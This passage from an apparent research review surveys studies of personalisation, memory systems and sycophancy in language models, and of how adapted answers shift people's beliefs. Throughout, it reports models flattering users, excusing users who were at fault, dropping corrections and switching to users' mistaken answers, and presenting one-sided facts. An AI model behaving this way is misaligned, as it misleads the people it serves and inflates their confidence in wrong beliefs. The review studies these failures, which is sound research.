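Irrelevant details are mostly an annoyance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a retired police officer a correct account of how GDP differs from GNP, then compared GDP to crime statistics. On standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered the tested models' accuracy by at most 4.3 points. Models differed widely in how well they left irrelevant details out. With both kinds of data, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 on this measure and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

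The sycophancy cases are more directly relevant to the 2023 warning. In a typical case, the profile says the user is a committed pragmatist who finds German idealism deliberately obscure, and the user asks for an evaluation of Hegel. GPT-5.4 replied that, given this preference, the main point was probably that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

To find the source of the slant, the researchers reversed the user's stated preference, for example from favouring one school of thought to favouring its rival. The slant of the answer also reversed in 94.8% of cases. This shows fairly clearly that the models took the direction of the slant from the user's opinion and not from assumptions about people of that age or profession. Tests with identity labels can't supply this kind of evidence.

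The size of the effect is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 49 to 55 for balance when they had no information about the user, so the score must partly reflect something other than personalisation. The profiles also put a strong opinion right next to a question on the same subject. Few people's records are arranged that way, though a good retriever would tend to place the two together.

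Human reviewers didn't seem to mind the slant. For usefulness, they rated answers to the evaluative questions 4.1 out of 5 with a profile and 3.9 without one. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would have no reason to expect the slant to go away.

As a remedy, the researchers also had the model consider whether it needed the personal information before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's balance score rose only from 14.9 to 34, compared with 99.8 when it had no user data, and GPT-5.4-mini still left out more than half of the useful options. It is apparently easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's profile than to keep the profile from influencing its answers.

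### Which useful options go missing

A shorter list of suggestions may be just what a user wants. It becomes a fairness problem if certain kinds of users keep missing suggestions that would have helped them. PRISK measures this with an attribute exclusion rate. An option counts as excluded for a user if it would be useful to that user and the answer leaves it out. For each option,

AER = exclusion rate among users with the attribute − exclusion rate among all other users.

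Suppose ten women and ten men ask how to earn extra money, and consulting would be useful to eight of the women and eight of the men. The model fails to suggest it to six of those women and two of those men. The exclusion rate is 6/10 for women and 2/10 for men, so the AER for women is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A value of zero would mean that women and men miss a useful suggestion equally often.

The result depends on who judges what is useful to each user. In PRISK a language model did this, and human reviewers agreed with its judgements about 84% of the time. If the model had judged consulting useful to only four of the women, and the answers had left consulting out for three of them, the AER would have been 0.1. In both versions, three quarters of the women who could use the suggestion don't get it. A stereotype in the judgements of usefulness can therefore lower the AER and hide the same stereotype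 in the answers.

When asked about side income, the models steered women towards selling crafts and freelance photography, and users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks. Users in poor health were less likely to hear about consulting and other better-paid work. Across this question and one about stress at work, 33 of 40 users got fewer suggestions than the generic answer contained, and one teenage musician got 13% as many.

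These patterns look like stereotypes about the listener, since the models linked the suggestions to gender, age and health, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers compared 42 kinds of side income across several attributes, so some differences would appear significant by chance. The profiles also differed in many ways, so a gap between women and men could partly reflect their jobs or education. Reversing a single attribute, as the researchers did with preferences, would be a stronger test.

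### Two weeks of real conversations

PRISK used invented memories, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real ones for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For about two weeks, 38 American college students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. They averaged 90 questions each, on subjects from statistics homework to car repairs.

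The researchers then measured two kinds of sycophancy that people often treat as one. Agreement sycophancy means flattering or siding with the user. Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject from the user's point of view, which a model can do without agreeing with anything the user has said.

To measure agreement, the study used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Models answered each one as if a student had asked "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the student was at fault in any way. The models answered with no context, with that student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a program had distilled from them. Changes are in percentage points.

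| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the five models, the profile did far more harm than the full conversations it came from, even though it was much shorter. Only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile.

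The researchers also replaced the students' conversations with random chats about facts and writing tasks unrelated to the student. Agreement still rose, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's results are less reliable than the others because long contexts often made its answers gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations.

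A model can therefore agree with a listener more often even when it picks up nothing from the listener's data. This added agreement is a problem for someone who needs to hear that they behaved badly, but it is weak evidence that models adopt the biases in a listener's data.

The results on perspective sycophancy, the tendency of a model's explanations to mirror the user's political views, are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, once with access to the student's conversations and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations did not significantly change the ratings.

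The models' explanations matched a student's politics more closely when the conversations revealed those politics. The researchers had each model guess the student's views and asked the student how accurate the guess was. The match was closer when the student rated the guess "very accurate" than when the model declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The student's gender and political side had no significant effect.

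This inheritance is modest and much smaller than the effect in PRISK. The difference makes sense because PRISK's profiles stated the opinion outright, while these models had to infer users' politics from conversations about homework and recipes. The sample of 38 students was also small, and many of them never discussed politics with the chatbot. A system with years of someone's political conversations could produce a larger effect, but nobody in this experiment had such a history.

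### Notes that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Bensal and colleagues tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that shorten conversations into stored memories. They built 598 simulated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view and the assistant politely corrects it. In one, the user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. Human reviewers found most of the conversations at least partly realistic.

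Afterwards a model answered a question on the same point. It received either the full conversation or the notes that a memory system had taken. The researchers looked only at questions that the model got right with no context, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer:

sycophancy rate = switches to the user's wrong answer / questions answered correctly with no context

These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

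| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On moral dilemmas, Mem0 cut GPT-5.2's accuracy to 55.7%, where chance would give 50%. Other models also did worse with Mem0 than with the full conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%, and Kimi K2.5's from 16.2% to 69.8%. The rise was usually much smaller on science questions, and MiniMax 2.5's rate was slightly lower with MemOS than with the full conversation. Models apparently stick to scientific facts better than to moral judgements.

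In one example, a user claimed that smoking habits are similar across dietary groups, so smoking needn't complicate a comparison of vegetarians with meat-eaters. The assistant replied that smoking often does differ by diet. Mem0's note recorded the user's belief and experience with dietary studies, but not the assistant's reply. With that note in the prompt, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's on a question about vegetarians.

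The researchers varied the conversations to see what the notes retained. When the assistant argued firmly against the user instead of encouraging them, the rate for moral dilemmas with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which records more of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. Mem0 therefore recorded the user's change of mind well enough, but not the assistant's objections.

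The way the prompt presents the notes also matters. Bensal and colleagues put the full conversations where memories normally go in the prompt, and in the same format. The rate for moral dilemmas was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% when the same text appeared with minimal instructions and 31.2% when real notes appeared in the memory format. Losing the correction and labelling the text as a memory both seem to raise the rate.

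Memory carried over users' correct beliefs as readily as their mistaken ones, so it can help or harm depending on whether the user is right. When the user was right and the model had been wrong on its own, stored notes led it to the right answer in 87% of moral dilemmas with Mem0 and about 38% of science questions. With the full conversation instead of notes, the figures were 72% and 40%.

An earlier abstract of *Recalling Too Well* reports a similar effect on stories and other creative work, which matched an irrelevant stored preference 87% to 91% of the time with memory systems and 47% to 55% with plain chat history.

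Bensal and colleagues tested three remedies on Mem0 with GPT-5.2, where the rate for moral dilemmas was initially 41%. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced it to 26.5%. Having Mem0 process both the user's and the assistant's messages reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%, about twice the rate with the full conversation. The summaries were roughly as short as the notes, so shortening a conversation doesn't have to make it one-sided.

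The summaries did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations, with 75.7% of answers correct compared with 73.6%. But the method has no way to update an old summary when the user changes their mind, which would become a problem over months of use. When the assistant's messages were included, the software relabelled them as the user's, so Mem0 recorded one user as believing both that it is better to break up by text and that breakups should happen in person.

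Correcting the record also works only if the chatbot objected to the user's mistake. If it agreed, even an accurate summary would show both the user and the chatbot supporting the mistake. In the models of belief change described earlier, this is how a person's own opinion can come back looking like independent support.

### Advisers and peers

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that personal information can make a model more likely to challenge the user. The paper separates changes in the model's manner, such as how much it validates feelings and hedges, from changes in substance, such as whether it accepts the user's view of the problem.

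In one experiment, nine models answered questions with and without a short persona describing the user's age, education, personality and similar traits. A judging model compared each pair of answers. If personalisation made no difference, the personalised answer would rank higher on any given quality in about 50% of pairs.

| Situation | More validating | More hedged | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
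| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | accepts the user's framing more in 26.8% |
| Judging who was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | accepts the user's framing more in 50.9% |
| Debate | not compared | not compared | more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% |

When giving advice, the models became gentler in tone and more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Kelley and Riedl explain that the persona gave the models information they could use to diagnose the problem differently. When judging who was at fault, the models changed only their tone. In debates, the model argued for a position, such as the sustainability of biofuels, and the user then agreed or disagreed. A persona made the model more open to the user's side. Replacing the persona with neutral text did not have this effect on the one model they checked.

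They also ran ten-round debates. The model abandoned its position more often when the opponent used their own traits in the argument, by appealing to personal experience. Having information about those traits did not by itself make the model do so significantly more often.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. They argue that personalisation makes an adviser more independent and a peer more accommodating. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't ask the same question in both roles. The results on moral dilemmas in *Recalling Too Well* also conflict with this explanation, because the model was acting as an adviser by saying what someone should do, yet memory made it follow the user far more often.

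A simpler explanation is that the results depend on whether the prompt contains the user's opinion on the question. The prompts in PRISK and *Recalling Too Well* contained it, and models moved towards it. In Kelley and Riedl's debates the user stated an opinion, and models became more open to it. Their personas contained traits but no opinions, so the models had no stored view to follow in the advice task. The politics test by Jain and colleagues also fits, since explanations moved towards the student's views only when the model could tell what those were.

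This explanation doesn't cover the cases where models sided with students in conflicts that the students had never mentioned. Kelley and Riedl used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and found no change in how models assigned blame. The difference most likely comes from the instructions. Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise when they supplied a profile, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions about the persona. Kelley and Riedl also rewrote the dilemmas in neutral language, which left fewer cues for the models to offer comfort. Testing the same dilemmas and profiles with and without the instruction would largely settle whether it caused the difference.

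The measurements differ too. In Kelley and Riedl's comparisons, a figure of 70% means that the personalised answer was more open, perhaps only slightly, in 70% of pairs, whereas a rate of 41% in *Recalling Too Well* means that the model gave up a correct answer 41% of the time. A model could easily become more critical by the first measure and less accurate by the second.

### Training a model on one person's text

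All these systems put the user's data in the prompt. Training the model on the user's own writing would be the most literal form of the adaptation that Takmaz and colleagues described. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trains a small module for each user this way and warns that biased personal data could lead to prejudiced answers. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) assembles each user's module from parts of other users' modules and warns that one user's bias could spread to others. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) generates a module directly from a user's profile and expects it to encode any prejudices in that profile. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) still lists the risk, although it reduces each user to a code of eight numbers.

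No published study appears to train a model on one person's text and then measure the model's bias or toxicity. On the usual tests, a model can even score well by reproducing a user's bias. *PEFT-U* (2024) includes judgements of hate speech on which users disagree, and a personalised model is marked correct when it matches its own user, even if that user sees nothing wrong with a slur.

Related studies show what such a study would have to control for. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, found that a small amount of extra training on harmless data can significantly change the toxicity of a model's output. If a model became more toxic after training on a user's text, that would therefore be weak evidence about the user unless the researchers also trained a copy on a similar amount of someone else's text. *Exposing Bias in Online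 Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) trained models on the posts of whole communities and tested them for bias. Models trained for more than two passes over the data tended to ignore the prompt and return to the community's favourite themes. This could be a bigger problem for a personal model, because one person's writing is a much smaller sample.

In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) checked personalised models for age bias, which is fairly close to testing whether such models amplify a user's own biases. But they trained the shared parts of their systems on 4,000 simulated users and varied only style, so their results can't show how one person's prejudices would affect a model.

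Any study would have to decide what a user's data represent. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) adjusts a model to each user's tolerance for toxic language without retraining it. The paper cautions that its profiles may reflect what users were exposed to as much as what they were comfortable with. Someone who has received a lot of abuse could therefore have a profile that suggests they are comfortable with it.

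### Whether the answers are more one-sided than the user

Nearly all of these experiments compare a model's answer with the answer the same model gives when it has less information about the user. Unless the user's own bias is also measured, this comparison can't show whether the model reproduces that bias or amplifies it.

*Recalling Too Well* allows a rough comparison between the bias in a user's data and the bias in the model's answers. In the main test, the user never gave up the mistaken view, so the user's side of the record leaned entirely one way. GPT-5.2 with Mem0 adopted that view on 41% of the moral dilemmas it would otherwise have got right, which counts as inheriting the user's bias rather than amplifying it. The record itself did become more one-sided, because the stored note often left out the correction made in the conversation.

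A PRISK profile may record that someone "strongly prefers" scientific realism, but there is no common scale for comparing the strength of that preference with the slant of an answer about a philosopher.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) measured the political leanings of 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American presidential election. They classified at least 50 posts by each person as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. Models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families then wrote replies in each person's name to posts that the person had actually answered. The models received either a label for the person's politics or a sample of the person's past posts with their nickname and biography.

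DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time when it had only a label for the user, and 95% when it had the user's past posts. For users classified as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% with a label to 13% with past posts. Nudo and colleagues conclude that richer data made the models more consistent with the user's side but also more extreme and toxic than the real people. They also conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users the most.

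This is amplification in the full sense, measured against the user's own posts. The figures for neutral users need some care, though, because the researchers averaged each person's posts. Someone who praised both parties equally often could count as neutral without writing many neutral posts. The results also varied between models, and the larger Gemini model was often partisan even when it had only a label.

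The models in this experiment were imitating the users, which makes them more likely to exaggerate whatever makes a person recognisable. A chatbot answering the same person's question about the election has a different task and could well exaggerate less. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with answers addressed to these users instead of written in their name.

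## Experiments on how adapted answers change people

A slanted answer does little harm if it doesn't sway the reader. Researchers test how much such answers sway people by comparing their beliefs, confidence or intentions after they use different versions of an AI system. Hardly any of these experiments use a stored profile. In most, the system adapts only to what the person has just said, and in some it doesn't adapt to the individual at all.

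### How people pass on stereotypes

People adapt to their listeners too, and this can spread stereotypes. In *How Are Stereotypes Maintained Through Communication?* (2003), Anthony Lyons and Yoshihisa Kashima taught participants about an invented group, then had them pass a story about one of its members from person to person. Some details fitted the group's stereotype and others contradicted it. Speakers favoured the details that fitted the stereotype when they thought their audience shared it.

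This is the effect described in the 2023 warning, but with a person as the speaker. Anna Clark and Kashima later suggested that it happens because details that fit a widely shared stereotype help people get along, even though details that contradict it are more informative. People already give up some accuracy for agreement when they talk to each other, so it is fairer to compare a chatbot with another person than with a perfectly neutral source.

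### A network trained on other people's answers

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, made that comparison as part of a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The main one had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
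2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. It called 65% of new arrays sad.
3. Fifty new people judged further arrays. After each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

Before seeing any of the network's answers, the new group called 49.9% of arrays sad. While working with the network, they called an average of 56.3% sad, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. These figures include only the answers participants gave before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they had learned to judge faces as sadder and weren't merely deferring to the network.

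Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on different sets of labels to find out why it exaggerated the lean. The table gives the lean as the number of percentage points by which "sad" exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in the labels | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with a slight lean added | 97% | 3 | 3 |
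| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With clean labels, the faces almost always determine the answer, and the bias stays the same size. With random labels, the faces carry no information about the label, so the network classified every array as sad, much as the error-minimising classifier labelled every woman a nurse. People's answers fell between these two cases because the task was hard and they were often wrong.

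Chatbots' records of their users are also noisy. A model trained on a few inconsistent remarks might exaggerate a slight lean more than one trained on a clear record, but Glickman and Sharot didn't test this.

For the human comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people called 54.8% of arrays sad, not significantly different from the first group. A new group then saw these answers and did not become significantly more biased, going from 50.6% to 51.5%.

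The network's bias was stronger and more consistent than the human partners' bias, and participants took its answers more seriously. When the researchers passed off the network as a person, participants still became more biased, but less so than when they knew it was an AI. When the researchers passed off people as an AI, participants' bias also grew, from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. Participants changed their answer in about 32% of disagreements with a partner they believed to be an AI, whether or not it was one. When they believed the partner was human, they changed their answer in 17% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person.

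By the last block, the people who worked with the network leaned 11 points towards "sad", compared with 3 points in the human answers it had learned from, so the loop as a whole amplified the bias. But the network learned from one group and advised another, and it gave everyone the same answers. A personalised version would learn from each person's judgements and advise that same person. It might have less effect, because people who lean in opposite directions would no longer all be pushed the same way.

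### Accurate partners and biased pictures

The same mechanism can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure and another overstated it by an average of 25 points. After working with the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their overestimate grew from 0.6 points to 2.7, and in a longer follow-up it reached 5.0.

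People therefore absorbed only a small part of the algorithm's bias, but they misjudged its effect on them. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. This is a problem for remedies that rely on users to notice a slant and discount it.

Only one of the main experiments measured a social stereotype. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. A hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after they saw these pictures. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share of White men chosen went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

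The participants may simply have treated the pictures as information about who becomes a financial manager. That would still be a mistake, because only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. The experiment had no follow-up, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to establish how long such effects last.

### A chatbot that follows the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths's experiment is closer to personalisation because the chatbot's examples depended on what each person believed. It tests their mathematical argument that examples chosen to fit a person's guess make that person more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

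The experiment used a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

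The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences. It might offer 8-10-12 to confirm "increases by 2" and 2-8-14 to contradict it. Both sequences satisfy the true rule, so the chatbot didn't need to lie in either version.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
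| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A further group had a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

The last row of the table matters most for ordinary use. The chatbot in that row had not been told to agree with anyone, yet its users did about as badly as those whose chatbot had been told to confirm their guesses. They became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong at the end. This is amplification in the listener of a belief they brought to the conversation.

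Some details weaken the result slightly. The difference in discovery rate between confirming (8.4%) and contradicting (14.1%) sequences was not statistically significant. People were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16.1%) than when they confirmed the guess (1.8%). Even if those 16% also gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate with random sequences would still be about 25%, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the gap between random and confirming sequences.

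On this task, the chatbot did better when it ignored the listener's belief than when it opposed it, which may seem odd because counterexamples ought to be the most useful evidence. One possible reason is that a participant can repair a contradicted guess without abandoning it. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers that increase by the same amount". A random list isn't built around the guess, so it can break several wrong assumptions at once.

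Batista and Griffiths point out that the puzzle is abstract and low-stakes. People hold political or moral beliefs more firmly, which could make those beliefs harder to change. The puzzle's rules also hid the narrow selection of examples, whereas someone with a medical question can consult another source.

### Questions that already lean one way

A system can also adapt to a user just by answering the question as asked. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examines this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People who thought caffeine was unhealthy were somewhat more likely to search for its risks, and those who thought it was healthy were more likely to search for its benefits. Across six topics, between 9% and 34% of search terms leaned one way. When participants chose their own food or drink to look up, only 8% said they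 had wanted to confirm what they believed.

The researchers assigned the questions at random to measure the effect of the answers. In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite prompts, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, their opinions on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates differed by about half a standard deviation in the direction of the prompt, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Google results had a much larger effect for nuclear energy (1.39 standard deviations), a similar effect for gas prices and a smaller one for crime rates (0.29).

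These figures overstate what happens in daily life, because the researchers gave everyone a one-sided question. Most people's own search terms were neutral, and their direction was only weakly related to prior beliefs (correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 on the six topics). The finding also mainly concerns beliefs that don't change. If two people with opposite views ask opposite questions and each gets an answer that matches the question, their views stay apart, which is inheritance rather than amplification.

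Encouraging people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader answers than the question called for worked better. People then revised their beliefs more, which suggests that many were open to the other side but had never asked about it.

People may ask more one-sided questions when they search through conversation. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied selective exposure, the habit of choosing information that fits what one already thinks. In their first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial subject, such as universal health care or student debt, before writing a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a conversational system with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same balanced collection, with 18 documents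 supporting the proposal, 20 opposing it and 9 neutral.

People who used conversational search asked more biased questions. In a second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion, and people's questions became more biased when that opinion matched their own.

Because the document collection was balanced, the extra bias didn't come from a skewed set of documents. The experiment also shows that the user's view affects the answer, and that an agreeable answer affects what the user asks next. A system with memory would store those questions as evidence of the user's interests, so its record would become more one-sided than the user was at the start.

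### Politics and a chatbot that takes sides

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) directly measured changes in political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in PsyPost, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot validated the participant's view, one questioned it, and one had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal health care as topics.

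The effects were modest. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The chatbot that questioned people's views made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The conversations were brief, and the experiments don't show whether the changes would add up over months or fade within days.

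The control group makes this stronger evidence of amplification than a comparison of only an agreeable and a critical chatbot. In that comparison, the two groups could differ just because the critical chatbot made people more moderate.

The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of a chatbot's facts and its validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. Attitudes ended up more extreme with an agreeable chatbot than with a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

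This fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot could mislead a user by choosing which true facts to present. It also means that removing the compliments but keeping the selective evidence would leave the more harmful part in place.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. This exception is important because that version was the closest to what people normally use. *DeliberationBench* (2026) similarly found that the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans barely changed across 4,088 conversations with six models (+0.03, not statistically significant). Deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss the issues with one another, had reduced that gap by 0.31. The result suggests that ordinary chatbots weren't driving the two parties apart, though a comparison of party averages could miss individuals who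 became more extreme within their own party.

Default chatbots thus had little effect on political opinions but inflated people's confidence in their guesses about a number puzzle. Developers may train chatbots to be careful about gun control but think less about how they respond to someone's theory about the sequence 2-4-6. If so, the risk may be greater on uncontroversial subjects, such as a business plan or a private grievance.

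### Advice about other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied private grievances in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They showed that models approve of users' actions far more often than people do, and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In two of these, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a dispute. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received approval and those who received criticism.

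| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew things about the conflict that a chatbot couldn't persuade them to doubt. But a full point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for a single conversation. People were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person after a critical reply (75%) than after an approving one (50%). Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

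None of the three experiments had a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral comparison, the one-point difference could mean that approval made people surer they were right, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The experiments show that an approving chatbot left people surer they were right than a critical one did, but not that approval made them surer than they had been before the chat.

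People trusted advice more and rated it higher when they thought a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, by contrast, an AI label made people much more willing to change their answers. People might reasonably expect a machine to be better than they are at judging the average mood of 12 faces in half a second, but they have less reason to expect that in a quarrel with a friend.

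Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they were about 13% more willing to go back to that adviser.

Longer studies are only beginning to appear. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 participants. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. This could affect bias too. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, a user's belief drifts back towards the middle between exchanges, and for many people that drift presumably comes from talking to friends and family. A chatbot that makes those conversations feel like hard work would weaken the drift.

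In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) still call for independent long-term studies, including studies of the effects on people's judgement.

### Tailored arguments against a false belief

An adapted answer can also move people away from a mistaken belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that person's evidence for three rounds, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later.

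The model in this experiment adapted closely to each listener. It had the person's belief and their reasons for it, which is more information than most chatbots in the sycophancy experiments had. If adapting to a biased listener were enough to amplify the bias, these conversations should have made the bias worse.

Later work supports the result and helps explain it. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and his co-authors reported in *Just the facts* (2025) that the effect depended on the model's use of factual evidence. Facts also moved people in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, but those facts were one-sided and made attitudes more extreme, whereas the facts in these dialogues corrected a false belief.

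It is less clear how much the tailoring contributed. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, some tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and similar traits. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones. But in live debates with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents only if it had personal information about the participant. In a project with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring added little compared with changes to the model's training and instructions. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

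These tests varied what the model knew about people's traits, which is different from varying whether it addressed their reasons for a belief. If a man believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave, the model needs to explain the flag, and knowing his age doesn't help. The results therefore don't show whether the conspiracy dialogues worked because they were tailored or because the model could answer almost any claim. They do suggest that a demographic profile adds less persuasive power than people often fear.

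*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a smaller experiment by Walter that tried to moderate people's views on American support for Ukraine. Walter gave one group a version of GPT-4o that argued for more moderate positions, and another group a version that confirmed their views. The moderating version reduced ideological polarisation, and some of the effect remained a month later, but it worked only for certain participants. The experiment has the same weakness as that of Cheng and colleagues, because part of the difference between the groups could come from the confirming chatbot.

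### Agreement and accuracy

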